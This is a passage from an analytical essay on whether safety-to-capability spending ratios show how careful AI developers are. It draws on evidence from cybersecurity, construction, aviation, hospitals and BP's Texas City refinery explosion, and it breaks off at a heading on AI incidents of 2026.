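Comparing industries also requires a single figure for many different firms. Suppose an industry has two firms. One spends 10 on safety and 100 on capability, a safety-to-capability ratio of 10 percent. The other spends 5 on safety and 500 on capability, a ratio of 1 percent. Pooling their spending gives an industry ratio of 2.5 percent (15 to 600), while averaging their ratios gives 5.5 percent, and neither figure describes either firm.

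The two averages differ because the industry ratio weights each firm by its share of capability spending, while the mean weights both firms equally. The second firm does five-sixths of that spending, so the industry ratio is close to that firm's 1 percent. The industry ratio is the right measure of how much safety spending accompanies each dollar of capability spending. The mean is better for describing what firms typically choose, although two firms this different don't have a typical choice.

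An industry's ratio can fall even when every firm's ratio rises. This could happen if the first firm raises its safety spending to 11 while the second triples its capability spending and more than triples its safety spending.

| | Safety | Capability | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 10, then 11 | 100 | 10% | 11% |
| Second firm | 5, then 18 | 500, then 1,500 | 1% | 1.2% |
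| Industry | 15, then 29 | 600, then 1,600 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Mean of the two firms | | | 5.5% | 6.1% |

The industry ratio falls because the firm with the lower ratio now makes up more of the industry. A headline could truthfully report that the industry had become less careful, even though both firms had raised their ratios. Glass.ai's 3 percent is the same kind of average, since it adds up the staff of four companies before dividing. The companies with the most employees count the most, and a small company with an excellent or terrible record would hardly affect the figure.

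An industry's average ratio may be the wrong measure for catastrophic risks. If any one developer could cause a disaster that affects everyone, the most careless of the leading developers could matter more than all the others combined. Comparing AI with aviation by a single figure for each would not show that developer's ratio.

### Safety spending from outside the industry

Funders outside AI companies also pay for AI safety, and their spending has grown so quickly that including it now makes a large difference to the safety-to-capability ratio. The largest charitable funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026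 alone, and in September it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year.

The online funding platform Manifund maintains the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which lists the main charitable funders. Their amounts add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The 2026 total is more than twice what Anthropic would spend on safety compute in a year if the 6 percent figure from July held all year.

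It is also about 18 times the $100 million Tom Barnes used for his 2023 ratio of 250 to 1. If analysts were right to expect more than $600 billion of American capital spending on AI in 2026, the ratio is now at least 325 to 1. The two ratios don't show a trend, because Barnes's $25 billion covered only building generative AI. But charitable giving seems to have grown at roughly the same pace as the industry.

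Public funding varies a lot between countries. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it did in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That alone equals the public safety spending that the 10,000-to-1 claim seems to be based on. A bill in the US House would give CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over four years, the new money would raise the institute's yearly budget to £90 million.

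Public budgets are no easier to classify than company budgets. The British technology trade association techUK puts the Budget's AI security measures at more than £415 million (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). These include £165 million for biosecurity, part of which will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory would also be useful against a natural epidemic. The government had commercial reasons for the package too. HM Treasury expects it to give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

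The same Budget set aside about £140 million for developing British AI. The government's ratio of new safety spending to new capability spending was about 3 to 1 if all the security measures count as safety, or a little under 1 to 1 if only the institute's £120 million does. Either ratio would be very high for an AI company. But investors already pay for most capability work, so a government has more reason to fund the work they neglect, and its higher ratio doesn't show that British ministers worry about AI far more than the companies do.

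Some outside money comes from the industry itself. techUK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to their models for the British biosecurity work. This contribution looks much larger if the credits are valued at the price customers pay rather than at the cost of running the models. Manifund expects $250 million this year from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose wealth comes from its large stake in OpenAI. It also notes that Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. An analyst could reasonably include any of these contributions in the industry's total or count it as outside money, but should count each only once.

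Universities' spending on safety research can also be counted twice, because much of it comes from grants that already appear in a funder's total. For example, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, two American government research funders, pay universities for work on AI interpretability and control through a programme called AI Forge.

In older industries, insurers and customers also pay for a good deal of safety. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars. Airlines pay for maintenance and pilot training, so a comparison between aircraft manufacturers and AI developers leaves out much of the spending that keeps passengers safe. A hospital that buys an AI system and has doctors check its answers is also paying for safety, but that cost doesn't appear in any AI company's accounts. American drug companies and nuclear operators pay fees that cover much of their regulators'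 costs, whereas taxpayers fund CAISI.

Whether an industry's ratio should include safety work done outside its companies depends on what the ratio is for. If it is meant to show whether society does enough about AI risk, it should include that work, along with what governments and universities spend on capability. If it is meant to show how much the companies care, it should count only the part of the outside work that they chose to fund. Even then, other outside money can affect the ratio. Suppose a company was about to spend $50 million on testing its models for dangerous abilities, and a charity pays an independent group to do the same tests. If the company moves its $50 million to capability research, its safety-to-capability ratio falls, although its models still get the tests and its managers may care as much as they ever did.

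## Whether safety spending follows risk and reduces harm

According to premise 3, a larger safety share means less harm. AI has too short a record of serious accidents to test this, so the best evidence comes from industries where researchers can count deaths, injuries or security breaches.

### Where safety money goes

Safety spending reduces harm only if it goes to measures that work, and some work far better than others. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues used existing economic analyses to work out the net cost per year of life saved for 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At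 those medians, $2.8 million could save one year of life through toxin control, about 58 through injury prevention or about 147 through medicine.

The analysts who made the estimates used different methods, although Tengs and colleagues revised the results to fit common definitions. Counting only years of life leaves out illness and damage to nature, which probably makes toxin control look worse than it is. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Two industries could therefore spend the same share of revenue on safety and save very different numbers of lives.

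The list included measures that nobody had fully adopted, so it doesn't show where money was spent. The think tank NCPA describes a follow-up in which Tengs, John Graham and a team at Harvard collected the annual costs and effects of 185 measures. One was the control of radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade. The team estimated that the United States could save about twice as many years of life by moving the same money to more cost-effective measures. The prices are about 30 years old, but the reasons for the mismatch still exist.

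One reason is that people tend to worry more about hazards that are unfamiliar, invisible or imposed on them, so voters may demand action on traces of a chemical in drinking water and ignore falls at home. Laws can then make the choice permanent, because once a rule requires a filter, a company has to pay for it however few lives it saves.

Organisations also spend more on safety after accidents. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) examines 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. In such an attack, criminals typically lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The researchers matched each victim with an organisation of similar size in the same line of business that had not reported an attack, and compared their security before and after the attack.

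| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |
| Security functions covered, out of five | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core types of product in use, out of four | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |

To separate the effect of the attacks from the general growth of security, the researchers used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change among the other organisations from the change among the victims. The victims added 0.6 core types of product on average while the others added none, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The difference in the total number of products could be due to chance. The data cover products, not budgets, so they show that attacks broadened organisations' protection but not how much more the victims spent.

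Some of this response was surely sensible, since victims learn something about their own weaknesses from an attack. But the two groups had almost the same protection in 2018 and did the same kinds of business, so the organisations that escaped were probably about as vulnerable as the victims, yet they did less about it afterwards.

### When useful spending looks harmful

Organisations with a history of attacks had more security products in 2022, but the attacks came first. The harm caused the spending, which economists call reverse causation. A simple comparison using only the 2022 figures can therefore make useful spending look useless or even dangerous.

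Differences in hazard can mislead in the same way. Without safety spending, a quarry might have 20 accidents a year and an office one. If the quarry spends $1 million and cuts its accidents to eight, while the office spends nothing, the quarry will still have eight times as many accidents as the office, even though its spending prevented 12.

In *Safety Investment and Safety Performance of Building Projects in Singapore*, Feng and Teo collected data on 21 completed building projects. They measured safety spending, including the value of time spent on training and meetings, as a share of the contract price. The outcome was the number of working days lost to accidents per million hours worked. Managers and safety staff on each project also rated its hazards, such as demolition, cranes and work on roofs, from 1 to 5.

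Projects with higher safety shares lost fewer days, but the correlation was only −0.34, weak enough to be chance in such a small sample. More hazardous projects both spent a larger share on safety (a correlation of 0.355) and lost more days (0.365), which hid part of the benefit. A partial correlation removes this effect. If *a* is the correlation between spending and days lost, *b* between hazard and spending, and *c* between hazard and days lost, the partial correlation is

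(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

With Feng and Teo's figures, this comes to −0.54, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They tried the same adjustment for seven other characteristics, including project size and client type, and none made much difference.

Feng and Teo also fitted separate curves to the more and less hazardous projects. The curves imply that, to keep losses to 100 days per million hours, a more hazardous project needed to spend about 2.4 or 2.5 percent of its contract price on safety and a less hazardous one 0.9 or 1.9 percent, depending on which of two formulas is used. The formulas disagree and each curve rests on only nine or ten projects, so these estimates are uncertain. Still, ranking these builders only by the share they spent on safety would have confused careful builders with those that had dangerous jobs.

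Feng's larger study, *Effect of safety investments on safety performance of building projects* (2013), covered 47 projects and added safety culture to the analysis. Basic safety spending prevented more accidents where the project was more hazardous and where the safety culture was stronger. Where both hazard and culture were low, it might not have prevented any. The study is also correlational, so safety culture could partly be a proxy for good management in general. But the pattern makes sense, because a harness protects only workers who wear it and is less useful on a site with little work at height.

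### Hospitals and security breaches

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) covered more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. The researchers measured investment by counting the security technologies each hospital used, such as encryption and fingerprint scanners. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach, although the researchers had expected hospitals with more technologies to have fewer breaches.

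Angst and colleagues explain this by suggesting that some hospitals adopt technology symbolically, buying it to satisfy regulators and the public without training staff to use it or connecting it to their other systems. Other hospitals adopt it substantively, as part of their daily work. No database records the difference, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their probability of a breach changed over time.

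The probability climbed steeply in one group but stayed fairly flat after 2006 in the other. The first group contained more of the small, older and for-profit hospitals that the researchers had expected to adopt technology symbolically. They had expected the same of teaching hospitals, but those did not fit the pattern. The link between extra technology and breaches grew worse every year in the first, symbolic group and showed no clear trend in the second, substantive group.

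How a hospital uses its technology plausibly matters more than how much it buys, but this study is weaker evidence for that than it first appears. The model sorted hospitals by their breaches, so one group was bound to have more of them, and nobody observed how the hospitals used what they bought. More technology also didn't visibly protect even the hospitals that supposedly used it well. The published coefficients imply that by 2013 each extra technology was associated with roughly 70 percent higher odds of a breach in this "substantive" group, compared with about 40 percent in the "symbolic" group.

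Reverse causation could explain part of this, because the main analysis used each hospital's average number of technologies over the whole period, including any it bought after a breach. Angst and colleagues checked by comparing technology in one year with breaches in later years, and the results hardly changed. However, this check can't rule out lasting differences between hospitals. For example, a hospital with more valuable records may buy more security and also attract more thieves every year.

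### A way around reverse causation

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a mandatory official survey of Israeli companies, which covered about 20 security precautions and whether the company had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. In a simple comparison of 993 companies, adjusted for size, industry and internet use, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher probability of an incident.

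The researchers then used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how many precautions a company takes but has no other connection with attacks. Their variable was whether the company said it had fully implemented security guidance that the government issued in 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. After the same adjustments, companies that had implemented the guidance used 1.24 more precautions than the others and were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have had an incident. Dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives an estimated reduction of 4.7 percentage points for each precaution. The result for the same companies and precautions therefore reversed once the researchers allowed for reverse causation.

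The companies most at risk were large, used cloud services and sold goods online. In the model, six basic precautions cut their estimated probability of an incident from 80 to 42 percent. These include strong passwords, two-factor authentication and regular updates, none of which needs a large budget. A company could therefore become much safer with hardly any change in its safety share.

The estimate of 4.7 points is quite uncertain. If precautions made no difference, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 9 percent of the time. The instrument is also imperfect. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the guidance as a sign of vigilance, but vigilant companies may also respond faster to warnings or hire better staff, and the estimate would wrongly include those benefits in the effect of the 20 precautions. But some companies may have implemented the guidance because of an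 earlier attack, which would make the precautions look less useful than they are. The survey also counted failed attacks as incidents, and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm.

Researchers can also check whether the spending came before the accidents, as Kwon and Johnson did in a 2014 study of American hospitals that Gandal and colleagues cite. Hospitals that invested before suffering a breach were less likely to have one later. Comparing the same firm in different years rules out the effect of fixed differences between firms. An experiment would be better still. For example, a government could offer safety grants to a random half of the firms that apply and count accidents in both halves.

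These designs are hard to apply to the few companies that build the most advanced AI, and differences in hazard would also be a serious problem. Like the quarry, the company with the most capable models may well have both the largest safety budget and the greatest risk, and there is no agreed scale for rating its hazards from 1 to 5.

### Airline profits and accidents

If safety costs money, firms that can afford more of it should have fewer accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this with 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. No good data existed on the airlines' safety spending, so Rose used their operating margins (profits before interest and tax as a share of revenue). Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, so that the cost of an accident would not affect the profits it was compared with.

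A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million flights. The estimate's margin of error includes no effect, but the relationship became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

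The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample and was unclear for the largest. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported safety incidents at the small airlines, while the largest reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. If so, extra money improves safety most at firms that are short of it. The leading AI companies can raise tens of billions of dollars, so their safety work probably depends more on what they choose to fund than on what they can afford.

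According to a Brigham Young University news release, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, so accidents were most likely at airlines close to their goal. Managers in that position may be tempted to save a little on safety to reach it, although Madsen doubts that they do so consciously. Airlines far below their goal were safer than those that had just met it, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that more money buys more safety.

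### Risk compensation

Safety equipment that works can still fail to reduce harm if people respond to it by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. A climber with a good rope may try a harder route, and a driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. Their choice may be reasonable, since they give up some of the extra safety for something else they want, such as a better climb or a faster journey.

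The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of this kind in 1975, about American rules requiring carmakers to install seat belts and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the equipment. Peltzman argued that drivers had offset almost the whole benefit by driving less carefully, so the rules had not reduced deaths. Some of the data suggested that deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians.

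Later evidence goes against the full form of this claim. In a 2003 study of seat belt laws across the United States, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater belt use reduced total traffic deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. Risk compensation need not explain the smaller benefit, because people who buckle up only when the law requires it may differ from those who already did.

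Risk compensation is more likely when people notice the protection and gain something from taking the extra risk. Steering columns are designed to collapse in a crash, but few drivers think about this, so it probably doesn't change how they drive. An AI company knows which safeguards it has added and can earn a lot of money by releasing a stronger model sooner, so compensation could be much stronger among AI developers than among drivers.

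### Safety research in an AI race

Models of AI races make this idea precise. In a simple example, two developers compete for a prize worth $8 billion. One chooses a speed of development *x* and the other a speed *y*, and the first developer's chance of winning is *x*/(*x* + *y*). Each unit of speed adds *h* to a developer's probability of a serious accident, which would cost it $40 billion. The first developer's expected profit, in billions of dollars, is

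8*x*/(*x* + *y*) − 40*hx*

Each developer should speed up until one more unit of speed adds as much to its expected accident loss as to its expected winnings. When both do this, each ends up at a speed of 1/(20*h*). The probability of an accident at each developer is *h* times its speed, which is 5 percent whatever the value of *h*. If *h* is 1 percentage point, each developer chooses a speed of 5. If better safety research halves *h*, each doubles its speed to 10 and the probability stays at 5 percent, so the added speed cancels the entire safety gain, as the full form of Peltzman's claim holds.

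The result changes if each unit of speed also requires chips worth $0.4 billion. Each developer then chooses a speed of 2.5 when *h* is 1 percentage point, and about 3.3 when *h* is half that. The probability of an accident falls from 2.5 to about 1.7 percent, so the safety research still removes about a third of the risk, compared with half if speed stayed the same. A shortage of chips or a legal limit on speed would preserve more of the benefit.

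Safety research could also increase risk. For example, a company might refuse to release any model with more than a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident. If its new model has a 10 percent chance, the company withholds it and the public faces no risk from it. If safety researchers then reduce the chance to 3 percent, the company releases the model and the public faces a 3 percent risk. The release may still be worthwhile if the model is very useful.

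The race with expensive chips is an argument for using the safety-to-capability ratio rather than the size of the safety budget. Suppose that halving *h* required each developer to double its safety spending, and that capability spending rises in line with speed. Safety spending then doubles, capability spending rises by a third, and the ratio rises by half. The risk falls to two-thirds of its old level, which matches the change in the ratio but is a much smaller fall than one would expect from the doubled budget. The ratio tracks risk here only because the example assumes that danger falls in proportion to safety spending, which nobody has shown for AI.

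## Cases where spending and outcomes came apart

Studies across many firms can estimate how often safety spending and harm go together, but they rarely explain what happened inside one organisation, as official inquiries and news reports sometimes do. In the best-known cases, large budgets failed to prevent embarrassing failures, or cheap measures coincided with large falls in harm. At one oil refinery, budget cuts came before a disaster.

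### JPMorgan's overlooked server

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, estimated in its 2014 annual report that it would be spending about $250 million annually on computer security by the end of the year, with 1,000 people working on it. Fortune (2014) reported that hackers stole contact information for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses from the bank that summer.

The hackers who breached JPMorgan started with an employee's stolen login. Most big banks also require a second, one-time password, so a stolen login should not be enough to get in. But the bank's staff had neglected to set up this two-factor authentication on one server, according to SiliconANGLE's *Flaw in single server opened door to record bank cyber-heist*. American Bankruptcy Institute's *Entry Point of JPMorgan Data Breach Is Identified*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that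 a simple fix to that server might have stopped the attack.

Two-factor authentication is cheap, but it is hard to apply everywhere. If a company has 1,000 servers and a 99.9 percent chance of securing each one, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that it has left at least one server open. A patient attacker may need only one. Spending more to protect the other servers doesn't fix this, so some of the money has to go to the tedious work of finding any server that was overlooked.

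Whether JPMorgan was spending a lot is also debatable. The budget was about $3 a year for each household and business affected, or roughly a quarter of 1 percent of the bank's revenue. By either measure, the same breach could count as a case of low spending with a poor outcome.

The outcome could also have been much worse. The bank said it had no evidence that the hackers had taken account numbers, passwords or social security numbers, so other defences may have worked. Nobody outside the bank knows how many other attacks the $250 million stopped that year. The breach is good evidence that a large budget doesn't guarantee basic precautions, but not that the money was wasted.

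### Airport screening

In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. The screeners worked for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had a budget of about $7 billion a year. They failed 67 of the 70 tests, according to an ABC News report that Security Magazine quotes. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

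The department's inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress that the technology, the procedures and the screeners had all failed, and that the results were consistent at every airport. Buying better machines would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The machine flagged the man with the taped explosive, but the screeners who then searched him missed it.

An earlier review of checked baggage had a similar result. ABC News reports that the TSA had spent $540 million on baggage-screening equipment and $11 million on training since 2009 without any noticeable improvement. Equipment received about 49 times as much money as training. This suggests that the agency found it easier to buy machines than to change how people used them, though it doesn't prove that the TSA should have spent more on training, since scanners cost much more than lessons.

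John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, objected that such testers know the screeners' procedures exactly and can hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. This is a fair reason to expect ordinary attackers to succeed less often, but screeners failed 96 percent of the tests, so attackers could do much worse than the testers and still often get through. Roth insisted that the 2015 tests reflected real conditions and that playing them down would be misleading. In 2017, after another classified briefing on aviation security, members of Congress still found the weaknesses disturbing, according to International Airport Review.

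In 2015 TSA screeners found a very low share of hidden weapons, yet terrorists had not destroyed or hijacked an American airliner since 2001. Whether the TSA was succeeding therefore depends on which of these outcomes is used to judge it. Screening may deter attackers who don't know how badly it works, but stronger cockpit doors, intelligence work and the small number of people who want to attack aircraft could also explain the lack of attacks.

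The tests are a better measure of what the screening money bought than fourteen years without a successful attack, because they provided 70 attempts to count. If those attempts were a fair sample, the true detection rate was probably between 1 and 12 percent. The absence of successful attacks can't provide an estimate nearly as precise.

### The Michigan checklist

Many intensive-care patients receive drugs through a thin tube, or catheter, that runs into a large vein. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause infections that are expensive to treat and sometimes fatal. In 2004 hospitals in Michigan began a programme to prevent these infections, directed by Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University. It centred on a list of five steps: staff had to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings while inserting the catheter, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine,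 avoid the groin where possible, and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed.

Pronovost and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero. The fall was 66 percent after adjustment for differences between hospitals. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* gives the same figure for the 103 units in 67 hospitals, and describes a Spanish programme in 192 units that lowered the risk by 50 percent in 18 months.

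Waters and colleagues, who studied the programme's costs at six of the Michigan hospitals in 2011, estimated that it cost about $3,375 for each infection it prevented, while treating one infection cost between about $12,000 and $56,000. Besides handing out a checklist, the hospitals measured their infection rates regularly and gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. Giving nurses that authority cost almost nothing, and a hospital could easily have spent far more on safety without doing so.

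The main weakness of the Michigan study is that it had no comparison group. Infection rates might have fallen anyway, for example because doctors everywhere were paying more attention to the problem. England ran its own version of the programme, Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections in adult units fell by 60 percent. English hospitals joined in groups at different times, so researchers could check whether infections were also falling in units still waiting for training.

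Those units were improving too. In their 2013 evaluation, Bion and colleagues found that the decline did not speed up once staff had received the training, and concluded it was probably part of a wider trend. For several years, English hospitals had been under strong government pressure to reduce infections. Units also differed a lot in how they detected and reported infections, and a unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections.

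Washing hands and using chlorhexidine may still work. The Michigan results were famous by 2009, so units waiting for the English programme may already have adopted some of the same steps, which would have hidden their effect. But the English result does mean that nobody should credit the whole 66 percent fall to the Michigan programme. If the programme caused only a quarter of the fall, preventing each infection cost $13,500 instead of $3,375. That is close to the lowest estimate of what an infection costs to treat, so the programme would still roughly have paid for itself, even before counting lives saved.

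In 2011 Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues reported that deaths among older intensive-care patients had fallen somewhat more in Michigan than in nearby states. The programme probably did some good for very little money, though less good than the simple before-and-after figures suggest.

### Confidential reports from pilots

The benefits of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System are even harder to measure. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

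Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes to NASA in confidence. NASA removes their names and warns people who can fix the problem. If pilots keep confusing two taxiways at an airport, for example, the airport can change the signs. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots and can punish them, pays for the system. It generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days.

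The Institute of Medicine, in *To Err Is Human* (2000), put the Aviation Safety Reporting System's budget at about $2 million a year and its intake at about 30,000 reports, or less than $70 per report. Fatal accidents on American airlines have become far rarer since the system began, but no one can say how much of the improvement came from the reports, because engines also became more reliable and pilots trained in better simulators. The TWA crash that led to the system also led the government to require equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and the effects of the two measures overlap.

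The number of reports is not much help either. Reporting is voluntary, so an increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to admit mistakes. But it is fair to credit the system with bringing many hazards to the attention of people who could remove them.

This may be enough, given the price. If the budget was $4 million a year in today's money, then at the $10 million per life that Jones used, the system would justify its cost by preventing one death every two and a half years, or about one fatal airliner crash every two centuries. It would be surprising if it had prevented fewer deaths than that, although this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

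### Budget cuts at Texas City

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 is a strong example for people who think that budgets matter. It killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers were restarting a unit that makes components of petrol after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower about 50 metres tall without letting any out, while faulty instruments and alarms failed to show them how full it was.

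The liquid overflowed into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. It shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers that the refinery had placed close to the drum.

Investigators traced several of these conditions to years of cost-cutting, first under the previous owner, Amoco, and then under BP, which merged with Amoco in 1999. Capital spending at the Texas City refinery fell 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending fell 41 percent over much of the same decade. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent, and Texas City nearly met that target. BP's executives asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005, but the refinery's manager persuaded them to restore just under half of it.

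These cuts affected the unit that exploded. In *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (2007), the Board's chair told Congress that the refinery had cut its training positions by nearly 75 percent. In 1999 it removed one of the two operators who watched the controls of this unit and a neighbouring one, and in 2001 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch. On the day of the accident, six important alarms, instruments and controls were not working properly.

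Cost was also one reason the open stack stayed in use. Refineries can connect such drums to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour before it can form a cloud. In 2002, engineers designing a flare for another unit asked whether its pipe should be large enough to serve this unit too. Managers chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000.

Connecting the unit would have cost more than the price of a wider pipe. In 1993 Amoco rejected a $400 million plan to replace every open stack at the refinery and rebuild its sewers. But even if connecting this one unit had cost $15 million, a hundred times what managers saved, it would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1.5 billion accident by one percentage point. That calculation doesn't include any value for the workers' lives.

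A BP spokesman disputed the link to the company's budgets, telling Oil & Gas Journal that its own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, did not have enough information to determine whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to save money, but it concluded that BP had not always provided the resources needed for safety.

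These findings can be reconciled. The immediate cause was an overfilled tower, not a budget decision. The Board claims that years of cuts left the refinery with broken instruments, badly trained and tired operators, and an open stack, which made overfilling more likely and more deadly. That claim is well supported, although money was not the only problem. For example, the refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Panel's report, and moving the trailers would have cost very little.

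### How low injury rates hid the danger

BP's managers tracked the recordable injury rate, which was the wrong safety measure for this danger. It counts injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. At Texas City the rate had fallen by 70 percent, according to BP, and in July 2004 the refinery told a visiting executive that the rate was its best ever. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that the contract workers in the trailers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their safety record when the explosion happened.

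Most recordable injuries come from accidents such as falls and car crashes. Engineers call preventing these injuries personal safety, and it involves measures such as handrails and seat belts. They call preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks process safety. These disasters are rare, and preventing them takes different work, such as inspecting pipes and testing alarms.

Suppose a refinery has 100 ordinary injuries a year and a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an explosion that would injure 180 people. Managers then cut the ordinary injuries to 30, while neglected equipment raises the chance of an explosion to 1 in 20. In 19 years out of 20, the refinery will report that injuries have fallen by 70 percent. Even counting the nine injuries a year that explosions would now cause on average, the expected total falls from about 102 to 39, although an explosion has become five times as likely.

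The official injury rate also leaves out deaths, so the deaths of three workers at Texas City in 2004 did not make it worse. The rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004. It counted for 10 percent, while cutting costs counted for 50 percent. BP's managers increased the bonuses despite the deaths.

Leaks and earlier overfilling were more useful warnings. The number of leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the same tower beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of its start-ups, and nobody reported or investigated these as near misses.

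Spending figures would not have given a clear warning either. According to a consultancy that compares refineries, Texas City was spending more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. BP's managers treated the difference as waste and aimed to close it by cutting maintenance by 25 percent. But a refinery in poor condition needs more maintenance than a sound one, so Texas City could spend more than its competitors and still not spend enough.

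Total maintenance spending at the refinery rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Merritt says that most of the extra money the refinery spent between 2000 and 2004 went to environmental projects and emergencies, while its long-standing equipment problems remained. Anyone who judged the refinery by its maintenance budget would have thought it was becoming more careful just before the worst American workplace accident in 15 years.

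### What BP's later spending achieved

After the explosion, BP promised to spend about $1 billion on the refinery over five years, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. When inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, returned in 2009, they found improvements but issued 270 notices for hazards BP had failed to correct, the U.S. Department of Labor reports. A year later, BP agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty and set aside $500 million for safety work at the site, according to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*.

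OSHA says in another fact sheet that four more fatal incidents at the refinery after 2005 killed one BP employee and three contractors. BP told the Center for Public Integrity that OSHA's findings did not reflect the progress it had made since the explosion. The refinery did not have another disaster on the scale of the 2005 explosion before BP sold it in 2013.

BP's spending did not prevent all further deaths or fix every known hazard within four years. It may well have prevented another major explosion, because it paid for repairs to dangerous equipment. But eight years without one is weak evidence of that, and BP was also under much closer supervision after 2005, which could have improved safety even with a smaller budget.

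BP may not have applied the lessons of the Texas City refinery explosion to its other operations. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, a Chemical Safety Board investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City. Insurance Journal reports that BP and the rig's operator, Transocean, had again focused on injury rates instead of the dangers of drilling.

### The AI incidents of 2026

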